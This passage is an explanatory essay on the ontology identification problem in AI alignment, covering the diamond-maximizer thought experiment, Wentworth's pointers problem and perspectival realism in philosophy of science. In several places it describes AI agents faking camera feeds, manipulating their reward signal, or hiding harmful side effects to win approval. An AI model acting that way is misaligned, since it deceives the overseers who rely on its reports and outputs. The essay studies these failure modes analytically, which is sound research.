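# Specifying stable values for agents whose world models are perspectival

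## What goes wrong when values are written in the terms of a world model?

The ontology identification problem is how to keep an agent pursuing the same things in the world when its representation of the world changes. It comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial agents do what people want. Anyone who states a goal has to use some vocabulary (atoms, people, temperatures, diamonds), which an agent may discard as it learns. Some philosophers of science also hold that every model describes the world from a standpoint, with its own instruments and its own choice of what to leave out. If they are right, there is no standpoint-free description in which to state the goal permanently.

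### An agent that makes diamond

The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses it in the tutorial *Ontology identification* because diamond, unlike happiness or justice, seems to have a crisp definition: the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If even this goal is hard to write down in a way that lasts, a goal about human welfare will be at least as hard.

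The machine needs a world model to act. This is the representation it uses to predict its observations and the effects of its actions. If the machine sees through a webcam, the pixel values are observables, meaning variables whose values it can read from its senses or instruments. Carbon atoms are latent variables, which are unobserved things the agent posits to explain what it observes. The model's ontology is the kinds of things and states it contains, such as atoms of the various elements and the bonds between them. In philosophy "ontology" also means the study of what exists, as Rao Pärnpuu (2016) points out in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, but here it has its computer science sense. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The diamond machine's utility function counts the carbon atoms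 with the right bonds in a possible future, as the world model describes it.

A utility function written in the terms of a world model is evaluated on the model rather than directly on the world. Defining it over webcam images instead would keep its terms stable when the agent's model of physics changes, but a machine built to maximize images of diamonds can get them by putting pictures in front of its camera. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed to prevent this kind of self-delusion by defining utility over a model that the agent learns from its observations and actions. The designer would begin with specifications that match the valued objects in the learned model, and most of the difficulty lies in this matching.

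### Two ways to lose track of diamond

*Ontology identification problem*, the tutorial's companion page on Arbital, distinguishes two reasons why the match might fail.

One problem is that the programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of. They can define a carbon atom as an atom whose nucleus has six protons, and a proton as an arrangement of quarks, but they cannot rule out that quarks consist of something more basic. Physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century. A definition that stops at today's particles assumes, perhaps wrongly, that those particles are fundamental.

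The other problem is that the programmers don't know how the machine represents the world. Even if physics were complete and they knew exactly what diamond is, they would still have to find it in a memory full of ones and zeros, where they can confidently read only the part that represents pixels. They might hold graphite and then a diamond up to the camera and watch which parts of the memory change. That works until the machine finds a more efficient encoding and represents carbon somewhere else in its memory.

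The extreme case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealization of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI treats every program that turns its actions into predicted observations and rewards as a hypothesis about its environment. It initially gives simpler programs more weight, then shifts weight toward those that predict well. We know what such a program's output means, because it is a forecast of webcam data, but its inner workings have no known meaning. Yudkowsky imagines a program that predicts well because it simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and tries to predict AIXI's next input. To learn from this program how much diamond there is, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization and extract an estimate from its thoughts, if they contained one.

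Proofs that capable agents have world models do not remove this difficulty. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of new goals must have learned to predict its environment, and gives an algorithm that recovers the predictions from the agent's behavior. But these predictions are probabilities of moving between states that the analyst has already named. The algorithm does not identify which of the agent's internal structures, if any, stand for carbon.

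Yudkowsky expects unknown representation to cause trouble first, since a machine would probably find a better way to encode diamonds long before it found new physics. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes a third source of trouble: the agent's own deployment changes the world that the words were meant for. Its example is "helpfulness", which it says becomes a different concept once AI-generated misinformation is everywhere. It adds that retraining on new preference data will not help, because people express the new preferences in the old vocabulary. That last step seems too strong, since people also revise their vocabulary, but the example does show that a stated value can lose its intended meaning without a revolution in physics.

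### The agent that can only consider atoms

Unknown substrate is the easier of the two to reason about formally, and Yudkowsky's main thought experiment is about it. The programmers know about atoms but have not discovered the nucleus or quantum mechanics. Their machine's world model represents each atom as a number for its element (6 for carbon), followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. An atom deep inside a diamond therefore appears as a 6 followed by a list of exactly four other 6s, and the utility function counts atoms represented this way.

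The count has to make sense in every future the machine considers, so the programmers restrict its hypotheses to simulated universes of classical atoms, with up to 10<sup>100</sup> particles in the tutorial's version. Yudkowsky calls the result AIXI-atomic and handles two difficulties by assumption. Classical physics can't account for even the glow of a hot object, so the story assumes that the programmers have patched its rules to reproduce everything they have observed so far. A description of the atoms in a universe also doesn't specify where the agent is, so the story assumes that each simulated universe contains a single enormously powerful computer, which is the agent, and that the agent knows how to turn simulated light on its simulated webcam into predicted pixels.

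On each turn, the machine considers every available action. For each one, it calculates how much diamond would result in each hypothetical universe, weights those amounts by each universe's probability, and adds them up. It then picks the action with the highest total. In a classical universe, the machine might well fill space with diamond.

AIXI-atomic then encounters quantum evidence, such as an experiment whose results its patched physics does not predict. A chemist in that position would decide that a carbon atom had always been an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and would still want diamonds. Deciding what the terms of an old utility function refer to in a new world model is called rebinding. AIXI-atomic cannot do this because the nuclear model is not among the hypotheses it can consider, and its programmers gave it no rule for applying "carbon" to a new model.

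A machine that can only model universes made of classical atoms can still look for the simplest such universe that fits its data. That universe probably contains a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the machine's webcam. This hypothesis predicts the experiments in full detail, strange as it sounds, so the machine need not become any worse at forecasting what it will see.

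Under the new hypothesis, the diamond on the laboratory bench is a pattern of activity in the giant computer rather than a set of type-6 tokens with four type-6 neighbors, so the utility function does not count it. The only carbon that counts is in the computer's own hardware and whatever surrounds it. The machine now chooses its actions for their supposed effects outside the simulation it believes it inhabits. Yudkowsky does not claim to know what such a machine would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamond in the universe where its programmers live.

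### Caring only about fundamental carbon

Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as an agent that cares only about diamond made of fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms with no smaller parts. This description of what the agent wants is exact, even though its flaw seems at first to lie in what it can believe. Comparing it with a second machine shows why.

Let the second machine consider universes of every kind, quantum ones included, and give it the same utility function. In a quantum universe the function searches for type-6 tokens, finds none and returns 0, whatever happens there. Write *A* for the set of atomic universes and *Q* for all the others. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

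$$EU(a) = \sum_{h \in A} P(h)\,U(h,a) \; + \; \sum_{h \in Q} P(h) \cdot 0$$

where *P(h)* is the probability of universe *h* and *U(h,a)* is the diamond to expect in *h* after action *a*. The second sum is the same for every action. It would still be the same if the function returned 7 in place of 0, because the machine's actions cannot change which kind of universe it lives in. So the ranking of actions depends on the first sum alone, and the first sum is, up to a scale factor, all that AIXI-atomic computes. New evidence does not drive the two machines apart either. Updating on evidence changes the relative weights of the atomic universes in the same way for both.

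Suppose the second machine is 99.9999 percent sure that it lives in a quantum universe, where turning a mountain into diamond and leaving it alone both earn 0. Its choice then depends entirely on the remaining one-in-a-million chance that some atomic computer is running the world it observes.

A machine that cannot believe in quarks behaves the same as one that believes in them but is indifferent to everything made of them. Widening the machine's hypotheses so that it comes to believe the truth therefore won't change its behavior by itself. The fix has to change how the utility function is linked to the model.

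Yudkowsky sees something similar in people who learn that the world is "only atoms and the void", in Democritus's phrase, and conclude that love and persons have no place in it. On this account, human desires evolved to respond to the brain's built-in representation of other people. A mental picture of particles does not trigger those desires, so the person reports that reality is meaningless. The parallel is speculative as psychology, but it conveys what it would be like to have a utility function that returns a constant.

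AIXI-atomic is a caricature. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has objected that the diamond example tempts people toward hand-written specifications, which everyone already considers a dead end. But the equivalence between the two machines does not depend on the specification being written by hand. If a utility function returns the same value for every outcome it cannot interpret, the agent's decisions will depend on the outcomes it can interpret, however improbable those are.

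### Two agents with different models

The diamond machine changes its own model, but the same problem arises when one agent serves another whose model differs from its own. John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* describes this situation. Wentworth represents a person as an ideal reasoner whose world model is a network of causes and effects, and whose utility function takes variables in that network as its inputs. Nearly all of these variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them instead of observing them directly. For example, people care about trees and other people's happiness, but their eyes detect only light.

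Suppose a machine with its own world model, presumably a better one, tries to help this person. Wentworth asks which variables in the machine's model or in the environment, if any, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means here. This is called the pointers problem because latent variables feel, from the inside, like pointers to real things. A short entry on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The pointers problem*, writes the missing correspondence as a function *f* that maps the chair in a model to the chair in the world.

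If the machine plans with the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes and may predict badly. If it uses its own model instead, the things the person cares about may not be defined there, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Engineering a better model for the machine does not help, because the faulty model is the human one, which nobody can redesign.

Some concepts fare better. Trees form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about the next. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different world model could pick out the pattern. In *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, a concept "binds to" reality when it lets its owner recognize new examples and predict their properties. "Tree" does well by that standard. The essay expresses less confidence about "monogamy" and "consciousness",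 which are closer to what people tend to care about.

Let *X* be the latent variables and *u(X)* the person's utility. The person never sees *X* and can work only with an expectation, E[*u(X)*], given what they have observed. But they value *u(X)* itself rather than the expectation, as an example from Wentworth shows. Suppose you pay someone to etch your name on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. You would much rather have your name there, even though you would never find out if the engineer left it off.

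As long as nobody can tamper with the evidence, an agent that values *u(X)* and an agent that values its own future estimate of *u(X)* will mostly act alike. They act differently when some action, such as faking the webcam feed, raises the estimate without changing *X*. An agent that values its future estimate has a reason to fake the feed, because doing so raises that estimate, while an agent that values actual diamond has none, because its present model predicts that the fake feed will add no diamond.

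The same thing can go wrong between two agents without any intent to deceive. Wentworth imagines a machine that learns a person's values by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in an obscure country. The person ranks such a world lower if the pictures show a mass grave, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The machine fits the person's estimates very well, but concludes that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

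Asking the person to rank the machine's possible actions instead of pictures does not fix the scheme. The person would need a model in which the action makes sense and which accurately predicts all its consequences. A premodern thinker, for example, could not have ranked proposals for genetic engineering. Observing the person's behavior is no better, because it reveals only estimates, and nothing about the welfare of people the person cares about but can never affect.

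Saying that the machine should serve the person's actual utility, and not the estimate, assumes that *u(X)* has a value in the world. But *X* is a variable in the person's model, and if nothing in the world corresponds to it, there is no fact for the estimate to be wrong about. Wentworth calls talk of one's values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, yet insists that people do want their values to actually be satisfied. Anyone solving the pointers problem would have to explain when such talk makes sense.

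Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, observed in a review of the essay that the problem is not new. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had described an agent whose goal is no longer well defined in its new world model, and called this an ontological crisis. Wentworth's version involves translation from user to machine rather than from an agent's old model to its new one. *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, an August 2026 survey, still lists both the pointers problem and the question of whether a goal survives when an agent rebuilds its world model. It found little research on what values refer to after a change of representation, though its compiler acknowledges that a lack of shared terminology may hide some.

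### Four kinds of change

"The model changes" covers very different events. Pärnpuu argued in 2016 that ontology identification is an umbrella term for several problems of unequal difficulty, and sorted many of them by the tools that might solve them. In the easiest cases a bridge law, a statement that ties a term of one theory to a term of another, is enough. In the hardest, two theories share data but no concepts. A simpler ordering asks how much of the old model is still there after the change:

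1. A new reference frame. A reference frame is a standpoint, such as a position or a state of motion, relative to which an agent describes quantities. If the diamond machine moves to a passing spaceship, the positions and speeds in its model all change. The number of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbors does not.
2. A refinement, which splits old possibilities into finer ones and keeps the old distinctions. The machine learns that carbon atoms differ in their number of neutrons. Everything it used to call carbon is still distinct from nitrogen, but it can now ask whether carbon-14 counts, much as people can ask whether a chimpanzee counts as a person.
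3. Replacement by a similar structure. The new model does not contain the old objects, even in finer detail, but something in it behaves much as they did. A quantum model has no little balls with definite positions. It does have stable patterns that bond in fours, and a translation from one model to the other may be good enough to use.
4. Replacement in which a valued thing disappears. Nothing in the new model plays the old part. Pärnpuu's example is an agent with orders to locate a sister who turns out never to have existed.

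Where a discovery falls in this list depends on the utility function as well as the physics. The discovery of the nucleus is a refinement for a chemist who wants hard, sparkling stones, and it hardly disturbs that goal. The same discovery belongs at the bottom of the list for a machine whose utility function recognizes only atoms without parts, because the new physics contains nothing the machine was built to count.

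## Can the problem be avoided by specifying values another way?

A change of model endangers a goal only if it alters the terms the designer used to write the goal. One response is to look for terms that no discovery will alter. The agent's observations are an obvious candidate, because they keep the same format whatever the agent comes to believe. Alternatively, the agent could keep using its original ontology for evaluation after finding better ones for prediction. The designer could also leave "diamond" undefined and let the agent learn what people mean by the word.

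### Goals about observations

As de Blanc points out, the possible sequences of observations are one part of an agent's ontology that a new model doesn't change, so a utility function over them never needs translating. AIXI, which uses this approach, receives a numerical reward along with its other observations and picks the actions that it expects to bring the most reward. Its best hypothesis about the environment may become very strange, but it still predicts rewards, which is all AIXI needs from it to choose an action.

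De Blanc finds reward signals unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the environment, and the signal is only a proxy for them. Some system outside the agent, such as a person with a button or a program connected to a sensor, has to send the signal, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate that system than to do the work. A goal about camera images has the same weakness, since the agent can put pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

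That goal is crude, though, and a better one exists in principle. Let *u(X)* again be the utility of the latent variables *X*, here the amount of diamond. For each action *a* and the observation *o* that follows it, define

$$v(o,a) = E[u(X) \mid o,a]$$

This is how much diamond the agent's present model expects, given what the agent did and what it then saw. Averaging over the observations that might follow an action gives back the original expected utility:

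$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,v(o,a) = E[u(X) \mid a]$$

An agent that maximizes *v* therefore chooses the same actions as one that maximizes diamond, although *v* takes only observations and actions as inputs. It also has no reason to fake pictures. If the agent tapes a photograph of a diamond over the lens, *v* is close to zero, because the taping is one of *v*'s inputs and fully explains the picture.

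But *v* depends on the agent's model. Suppose the agent buys a sparkling stone from a jeweler, and its model gives a 99 percent chance that the stone is diamond. It later learns that many jewelers sell moissanite, a different mineral that looks much the same, and its new model puts the chance at 60 percent. If *v* doesn't change, the purchase still earns 99 percent of the credit for a diamond. To recompute *v*, the agent has to know which variable in the new model stands for diamond. Finding that variable is the ontology identification problem, which rewriting the goal in terms of observations has hidden but not solved.

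The set of observations an agent can make may also change. De Blanc's formal model treats the signals an agent can receive as a fixed property of its body, and leaves open what to do when somebody replaces its sensors. A utility function over images from an old webcam is undefined for images from a new one that also detects infrared. The natural way to match the two kinds of image is to say that they show the same diamond, but this defines the match by the state of the world rather than by observations alone.

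Observation-based goals suit some jobs. For example, a program can learn to play a video game with the goal of raising the score it sees on the screen. This works as long as the designers want a high score and the program can't access the code that keeps it. But designers who want an agent to make diamond or improve human welfare care about something outside the agent's observations.

### A frozen ontology

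A designer could instead let the agent build whatever models it needs for prediction, but make it assign value using only the concepts it started with. People arguably do something similar. Someone who learns that a friend is made of cells still thinks of the friend as a person, and learning that a model isn't fundamental is no reason to discard it.

Freezing the ontology might also prevent some of the worst accidents, because an agent that never translates its utility function cannot add noise to it in translation. Stuart Armstrong's 2011 typology of AI ontology crises, listed on LessWrong's *ontological crisis* page, ranks the ways a change of model might damage a utility function. Armstrong considers the new function most dangerous when it resembles the old one but is very noisy, because people would struggle to notice the change.

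According to a reader's comment on the typology, an agent can never abandon its ontology if its designers specify both its initial probabilities and its utility function in that ontology. If its hypotheses are too limited to fit the evidence, it becomes increasingly confused, because updating only moves probability among the hypotheses it already has, and it ends up favoring the least bad of them. If its hypotheses are rich enough, it models its observations in the old terms, as the classical-atoms machine does when it infers a giant computer. Either way, the utility function still applies unchanged, but it may no longer correspond to reality as the designers intended. The agent avoids an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, but its designers still don't get the diamonds they wanted. The commenter also thought it quite unlikely that anyone would build an advanced AI this way.

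Both outcomes come from freezing the agent's beliefs along with its values. If the designer freezes only the values, the agent can predict with quantum physics while evaluating outcomes in terms of classical atoms. This removes the confusion, but the agent must now describe each predicted quantum outcome in atomic terms before scoring it, which requires a map from the new model to the old. A possible safeguard is to let the agent adopt a translated utility function only once it agrees with the old one on questions of value. This could catch a bad translation, but it doesn't provide a method for finding a good one, and two translations can agree on every case so far and differ on the next.

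Kosoy's review of Wentworth's essay on the pointers problem sketches a more flexible way to freeze the ontology. The designer fixes a set of states and a reward for each, but leaves the laws partly open, so each state and action allows a range of probabilities for what happens next. Every detailed hypothesis must come with an interpretation, a function from its own states to the fixed ones that respects those ranges. The agent gives each detailed state the reward of the fixed state it maps to. For the diamond machine, the fixed states might be amounts of diamond. Atomic and quantum hypotheses could both qualify, as long as each comes with a rule for how much diamond its states contain.

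This looks like the best version of the proposal, since the agent can learn new physics without losing its goal, but it depends heavily on the interpretations. Two hypotheses might predict exactly the same observations while only one of them counts moissanite as diamond, and then no evidence could distinguish them. Kosoy acknowledges that such ambiguities make it unclear what the agent can be sure of learning.

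Freezing the ontology is harmless where people define it by agreement, as in chess, where nothing a program could learn about physics would change what counts as checkmate. It is also fairly safe while programmers supervise every change. Pärnpuu observed that ontology identification was not yet a practical problem in 2016, because programmers either designed the whole representation and kept it static, or left the system some leeway but controlled its parameters and tested it. Arbital offers similar hope for AIs that only carry out particular orders, if programmers can read changes to the representation fast enough, or if routine changes leave some levels of it intact.

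These conditions become harder to meet as agents learn more. De Blanc remarks that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. Its owners therefore have an incentive to unfreeze the ontology. Pärnpuu imagines a program for analyzing gene sequences that discovers more basic parts of genes than its programmers knew about. Their tests could hardly have covered that case. A large neural network develops its own representation during training, and its developers can read only part of it, so they may not know what they would be freezing.

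### Learning what people mean

A child learns the word "dog" by hearing it, seeing some dogs and working out the rest, without anyone attaching the word to a particular structure in the child's brain. In the discussion on Arbital, Christiano objects to the diamond example on the grounds that a machine would also have to learn language from its perceptions, in a world it doesn't yet understand. If so, whatever process taught the machine what a programmer is can teach it again if it adopts a new physics. More likely, it won't need to relearn the word, because its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to will change along with its beliefs about physics.

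Christiano therefore thinks the difficulty is an artifact of the diamond example and the hand-written specifications it invites. He says the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently had the same response. He agrees that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem, but finds the diamond example a very strange way to attack it.

An agent might put this idea into practice by storing pictures labeled "diamond" and, after each change of model, looking for whatever in the new model best explains them. Arbital discusses a similar approach, identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. This requires a model in which the agent can look up causes, such as a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents the world as variables that influence one another over time. But lamps, photographers and advertising budgets also help to explain why a picture of a diamond exists,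 so the agent needs some way to pick out the stone from the other causes.

People make this kind of choice with little help. As *implications of automated ontology identification* points out, they discuss a concept until they "get it", and can then see that they share its boundaries, perhaps after very few examples. The paper adds that this is not much like training a black box. People also have similar brains and lives, so their success is weaker evidence about a machine, whose concepts may not resemble theirs.

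Even a machine that learned today's concepts perfectly might extend them badly. When people meet a situation far outside their experience, they revise their concepts in ways that depend partly on what they care about. Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon for a diamond maximizer is a small example. A dataset of factual questions with agreed answers doesn't contain information about how people would make these revisions. Christiano could answer that the machine should also learn how people revise their concepts, but then it would have to learn about their values before it could finish learning what their words refer to.

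Alternatively, the machine could infer values from what people do. Suppose a person's behavior *π* comes from a planning process *d*, mistakes included, applied to a utility function *U<sub>h</sub>* over the states of the person's model. The machine wants a utility function *U<sub>m</sub>* over the states of its own model. If *τ* takes each of the machine's states to the matching state in the person's model, then *U<sub>m</sub>* is *U<sub>h</sub>* applied after *τ*. As long as *τ* has an inverse, we can define a new planning process *d′* that accounts for the same behavior:

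$$d'(U_m) = d(U_m \circ \tau^{-1}) = d(U_h) = \pi$$

The model of human error *d′* is good enough for the machine only because it contains the translation *τ*. For example, someone might reward the machine because a hacked video feed shows a diamond in its vault, when in fact the machine has stolen the diamond. Whether we call this a human mistake or a mismatch between two models, the machine needs the translation.

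Christiano thinks any workable method of inferring values would have to handle the translation anyway, so solving it separately would gain little. That may be good advice about where to work, but naming the problem has helped at least one researcher, who had expected very good models of human irrationality to be enough and became much more skeptical after noticing the translation step.

### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

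Even if Christiano is right that the machine always knows what people mean, it might not act on that knowledge. Wentworth gives the example of an AI that maximizes how often a person pushes a button. The person promises to push it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person intends and still provide a design with unwanted side effects, if the person is unlikely to notice them before pushing the button.

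The example comes from an exchange below Wentworth's essay. A reader argued that an advanced AI would understand English very well, so people could find the right variables in its model by describing them in English. The reader treated making the AI care about those variables as a separate "motivation problem". Wentworth replied that the people who construct the AI's feedback signal need some way to point to the variables, and that it isn't enough for the variables to exist somewhere in the model.

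The reader responded by imagining several aliens. If an alien already obeys every command it understands, a precise English phrase is a sufficient pointer. If it learns only by conditioning, a pointer is a set of labeled examples, and if only neurosurgery can change its values, a pointer is a cluster of neurons. What counts as a pointer therefore seems to depend on how the alien's motivation works. Wentworth thought finding the pointer was essentially the same task in each case. The phrase has to cover everything the alien wouldn't guess for itself, the examples must leave no room for gaming, and the surgeon has to find the right neurons.

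The reader's distinction seems worth keeping, because a machine with no concept of happiness needs a different remedy from one that understands happiness but is indifferent to it. Only the first has a problem with its ontology. The claim about English is less certain. Another participant suggested that an AI's concept of a fusion generator might cover only the most efficient way of doing fusion, while a person's concept includes safety guidelines. Successive theories in physics have also used the word "gravity" for quite different things.

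### Values written in ordinary language

Developers of large language models nevertheless rely heavily on English. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec both describe in prose how a model should behave. This approach is more plausible now than when Christiano raised the objection. GPT-4 could arguably already recognize what people value nearly as well as an ordinary person, which suggests that machines can learn such concepts from human text. Skeptics reply that a very powerful system would have to do much better than that.

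A prose document has an advantage over a hand-written utility function because it doesn't mention the model's internal variables. A developer can therefore give the same text to a successor with a completely different representation. But each model then has to work out what "harm" and "honesty" refer to, and how far they extend to cases the writers never considered.

Developers who write a value down still have to train the model to care about it, typically by having people or other models grade its answers against the text. De Blanc's complaint about reward applies to these grades too, because a grade is a proxy for what the writers wanted to happen. A model could understand "harm" exactly as the writers do and still learn to give harmful answers that the graders don't recognize as harmful.

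## What does it mean for a world model to be perspectival?

Most attempts to avoid the ontology identification problem ended up needing some translation between models. How much translation is possible depends partly on what models are, and philosophers of science disagree about that. One group, the perspectival realists, holds that scientific knowledge always comes from a situated standpoint but is still knowledge of a mind-independent world.

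Perspectival realists want to keep as much of traditional scientific realism as they can. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, a traditional realist believes that the world exists independently of minds and theories, that people can have justified true beliefs about it, and that scientific terms refer to things in it. Perspectivists add that people always produce and judge scientific knowledge in a particular period, with the instruments and assumptions of the time, and in one of many disciplines that may model the same object differently. They think nobody can step outside these circumstances to compare a theory directly with the world, which would require what they call a God's-eye view, or a view from nowhere.

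### Giere's analogy with color vision

Ronald Giere started the current debate with *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), which compares science to color vision. Human eyes respond to a narrow range of wavelengths, and some other animals' eyes respond to different ranges. The colors a person sees therefore depend on both the scene and the person's visual system.

Giere first extends the comparison to scientific instruments, which are selective in the same way. The Compton Gamma Ray Observatory, for example, had a telescope that responded only to gamma rays within a certain range of energies. A CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scan detects gamma rays to show which parts of the brain are active. Which scan to use depends on what you want to know. Giere then makes the same claim about theories. He thinks of a theory as a set of models that scientists build from general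 principles, and each model captures only some features of its target.

No model fits its target in every respect, so Giere prefers to call a good model similar to its target, in the respects that matter for some purpose, rather than true. When he does discuss truth, he writes that "truth claims are always relative to a perspective". Holland, de Regt and Drukarch (2024), in *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation*, explain that he means scientists first have to choose their instruments and theoretical principles, and their claims are then true or false relative to those choices.

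Giere answers the charge of relativism by saying that there is still a fact of the matter about the object. If a claim could be true in one perspective and false in another, with nothing further to settle, people with different perspectives would have nothing to argue about. Massimi (2012), in *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes*, illustrates Giere's reply with an experiment by the architect Filippo Brunelleschi, who painted the Baptistery in Florence and made a hole in the painting. By looking through the hole from the spot where he had painted it, and using a mirror, he could check that the picture matched the building. The Baptistery is there wherever you stand, though you can only see it from some vantage point.

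Michela Massimi does not think it is enough to say that people observe things from somewhere, because realists and anti-realists already agree on that. Giere was arguing against "objectivist realism", which *Scientific perspectivism in the phenomenological tradition* takes to be the view that science delivers a complete picture of the world, free from all subjective factors. A realist can give up that ambition and still think that scientific claims are simply true or false. So Giere's claim seems either too weak to be interesting or so strong that it becomes relativism.

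### Massimi's account of truth

Massimi's solution is to let the justification of a scientific claim, but not its truth, depend on a perspective. She defines a scientific perspective as what an actual scientific community does at a given time. This includes the claims the community makes, the experimental, theoretical and technological resources it uses to make them, and the principles it uses to justify relying on those resources. Whether a claim is true depends on how the world is. Electrons have electric charge whatever anyone's perspective, but a physicist's reasons for believing this come from other beliefs, including beliefs about how meters and magnets work.

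J. J. Thomson's experiments of 1897 show how the two can differ. Thomson was studying cathode rays, the beams that travel between two electrodes in a glass tube with most of the air pumped out. He concluded that the rays consisted of negatively charged particles much lighter than atoms, and that these particles were not electrons. Joseph Larmor had used "electron" for an immaterial structure in the ether, an elastic fluid that was supposed to fill space. Thomson's particles were material, so he called them corpuscles, and he still resisted the word "electron" in 1906.

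On Massimi's analysis, Thomson's belief that cathode rays were negatively charged particles, which he called corpuscles, came from reliable experiments and was very likely to be true. His belief that they weren't electrons also fitted everything else he believed, so in one sense he was justified in holding it. But it rested on a speculative theory of the ether. Someone who examines the sources of Thomson's beliefs can see that this source was unreliable, and physicists now call his corpuscles electrons.

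Massimi therefore also uses each perspective to assess claims from other perspectives. She adapts MacFarlane's (2005) distinction between the context in which people use a sentence and the context in which they assess it, without adopting relativism. *Making Sense of Relative Truth* defines a relativist as someone who allows the truth of a sentence to vary with the context of assessment as well as the context of use. For Massimi, the context of use is where a community makes a claim and sets what she calls standards of performance adequacy for it, such as accuracy, testability and usefulness for further research. In the context of assessment, another community uses its own evidence and methods to check whether the claim still meets those standards.

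Massimi's main example is the claim that water is a liquid with viscosity, or resistance to flow. In hydrodynamics, physicists treat water as a continuous fluid. They accept the claim because it agrees with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and because they can test it by measurement. In statistical mechanics, physicists treat water as a huge number of molecules. Viscosity is not a basic property in these models, but physicists can derive it from the statistics of how the molecules flow. When neighboring layers of water move at different speeds, momentum passes between them, which slows the faster layer and speeds up the slower one. According to Holland and colleagues, Massimi counts the claim as true across perspectives because this derivation confirms, from outside hydrodynamics, that the claim meets hydrodynamics' own standards.

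The standards can't be entirely private to one community, or each community could certify its own claims. Massimi argues that scientists with different perspectives share standards such as precision, but that what meets those standards varies. A measurement that was precise for Newton may not be precise in a modern particle physics laboratory.

Viscosity is a favorable example because physicists can derive the fluid description from the molecular one. Massimi's account needs some kind of link between perspectives in general, and *Categorification of Perspectives* (Yaghmaie and Ahmadi Kakavandi, 2025) proposes adjunction as a formal one. Adjunction is a relation from category theory that connects two structures in both directions without requiring them to be equivalent.

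### Phenomena and natural kinds

If the world makes claims true or false, a perspectival realist should say what in the world does so. In *Perspectival Realism* (2022), Massimi says it is phenomena. She means stable events that belong to some domain of inquiry and are "modally robust". "Modal" refers to what could or must happen, not just what does happen. A phenomenon is modally robust if it could occur under a range of circumstances and if people can infer it from different kinds of data, using different models.

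One of Massimi's examples is the bending of cathode rays in a magnetic field. The event is stable because of a lawlike dependency between the electrical nature of the rays and their response to the magnet. Massimi holds that such dependencies are facts about nature and would be the same if nobody had ever studied them. Modal robustness, by contrast, also depends on data and on a community that can draw inferences from them.

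Massimi builds natural kinds, such as species and chemical elements, out of phenomena. Realists have often thought of a kind as a set of things with the same essential properties, and of science as the search for those properties. Massimi asks how this would work for *Linnaea borealis*, a small flower that the Dutch botanist Jan Frederik Gronovius classified in the eighteenth century. It has a Y-shaped stem and white or pink petals, but other flowers might have Y-shaped stems too, and there is no obvious point at which a slightly pinker flower would stop belonging to the kind.

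She thinks people identify the plant by grouping many phenomena. Morphologists study its stem and leaves, while geographers ask whether the plant in the Dolomites is the same kind as the similar one in Alaska. Others study its chemistry or its relation to the plants around it, and local communities may know whether it is poisonous or useful as medicine. A grouping counts as a natural kind if its phenomena display lawlike dependencies and support inferences that tend to lead to the truth over time. Later generations can revise the grouping. For example, the discovery of argon led Dmitri Mendeleev to add a column to the periodic table.

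Massimi compares the result to the philosopher Otto Neurath's imagined boat, which its sailors have to rebuild at sea because they have no dry dock.

A review of Massimi's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that the realist parts of her view aren't perspectival and the perspectival parts aren't necessarily realist. According to the review, only the lawlike dependencies connect science to the world, and they don't depend on a perspective. Kinds do depend on communities and their history, but the review objects that this blurs the difference between what exists and what people think exists. The objection about kinds seems more serious than the first, since any theory of how people come to know an independent world will naturally have one part about people and another about the world. But if a kind is partly a product of history, it is harder to say what a community got wrong when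 it grouped things badly. Massimi can answer that a bad grouping won't show lawlike dependencies, but that leaves open what to say when several different groupings do.

### A fork, a plate and four positions

So far "perspective" has referred to an architect's vantage point, a telescope and the practice of a whole scientific community. Quentin Ruyant's *Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract* (2025) tries to organize these uses, starting with two people at a restaurant table. You see your fork to the left of your plate, and the person opposite sees it to the right. The two descriptions seem to contradict each other, but Ruyant calls this a harmless contradiction because it disappears once each of you adds "from where I sit".

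The case is so easy because of accessibility, which means that you can know, at least in part, what is represented from a perspective other than your own. You can work out what the other person sees, or walk around the table and look. Ruyant adds that you must be able to do this without an irreversible conversion that changes who you are. Accessibility also provides some facts that hold for everyone. "The fork is on the right" is true only for the person opposite, but both of you can know that it is on the right for that person.

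Ruyant sorts views about perspectives by their treatment of relative facts, such as the fork's being on the left for you, and absolute facts, which hold from every perspective:

| Position | Do relative facts exist? | Do they rest on absolute facts? | Are other perspectives accessible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | No | There are none to explain | Yes, trivially |
| Epistemic perspectivism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
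| Ontic perspectivism | Yes | No, though absolute facts also exist | Yes, at least in part |
| Radical relativism | Yes | No, because absolute facts don't exist or nobody can know them | No |

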